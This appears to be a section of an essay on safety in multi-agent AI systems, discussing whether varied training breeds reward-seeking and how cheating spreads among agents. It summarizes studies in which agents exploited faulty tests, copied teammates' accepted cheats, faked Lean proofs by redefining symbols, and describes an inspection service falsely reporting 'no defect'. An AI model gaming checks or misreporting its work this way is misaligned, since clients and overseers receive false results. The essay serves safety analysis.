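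A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a habit that earns the reward on bridge jobs, and this habit is a million times more common than reward-seeking. Both always earn the reward, and each round of training doubles the frequency of whatever earned it. After 21 rounds on bridges, both have doubled 21 times, so the habit is still a million times more common. If the 21 rounds are instead spread over 21 kinds of job, each with its own habit that starts out just as common, each habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking works on every job, so it doubles 21 times and becomes slightly more common than any of the habits.

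The example assumes that reward-seeking learned on one job carries over fully to the others. It also leaves out better strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what the client wants and doing it, which would also double 21 times. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over them only on jobs where the grader rewards something other than what the client wants, such as a report that looks thorough. Varied training is therefore most worrying in fields where graders are easy to fool, and an orchestrator that serves every field would train in many such fields.

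The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model from different stages of its training that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The result may depend on the model or on how its developers trained it. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training or involved an orchestrator.

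If the prediction is right, it favors several orchestrators, each trained on one family of jobs, over a single one trained on everything. But it applies equally to broad workers, so splitting up the orchestrator wouldn't help much if all the smaller orchestrators called the same generalist worker.

### Bad habits that spread

Separate agents can learn from one another's misconduct, a problem that a single agent doesn't have. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents working on a problem could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) gives more details. The programming exercises contained a faulty automated test, which the instructions told agents not to exploit but allowed them to report.

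Agents who saw only honest work cheated 4% of the time, but 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every improper solution in one experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated. When agents moved to a new problem with no submissions to read, 70% of those previously shown an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been blank. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did.

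Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. That doesn't make the result unrealistic, because when Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round without an example to copy. But the models differed greatly. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

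Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a collection of code and ran the programming tool Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. But the result could equally be because Claude models are less prone to copying, as Vaid's results suggest.

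Similar things have happened in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents had to prove theorems in Lean. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The false proof went into a shared library, where other agents found it while looking for good techniques. Redefining the symbols exploits the same gap between proof and statement that troubles mathematicians who use Lean.

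Exposure may matter less in practice than in Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. It suggests that most agents wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Even so, these results cast some doubt on the idea that services keep one another honest. Five critics that read the same record may all learn the same bad habit from it. Drexler's preference for critics without memory or shared information would help, because an agent can't copy work it never sees. But most services need one another's results, and the orchestrator has to pass those on. The orchestrator could keep a cheat from spreading by withholding work that contains it, but only if it recognized the cheat first.

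Some knowledge of the specialists' work can help a coordinator catch false reports. Suppose a completeness check rejects inspection reports with blanks, so the inspection service writes "no defect" for a truss member that is hidden behind a sign in its photographs. If the report goes into the shared record as an example of accepted work, other services may start filling their own gaps in the same way. A coordinator that knows a little about trusses could ask how the service inspected the hidden member, while one that knows only which services have good records would probably pass the report on.

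An agent that recognizes a problem also needs some authority to act on it. The website tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents in the DeepMind study objected to the cheating. They audited fake proofs, warned the others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop it. The city could let any of its services halt the bridge job and call an engineer, but not restart the job or choose its own replacement.
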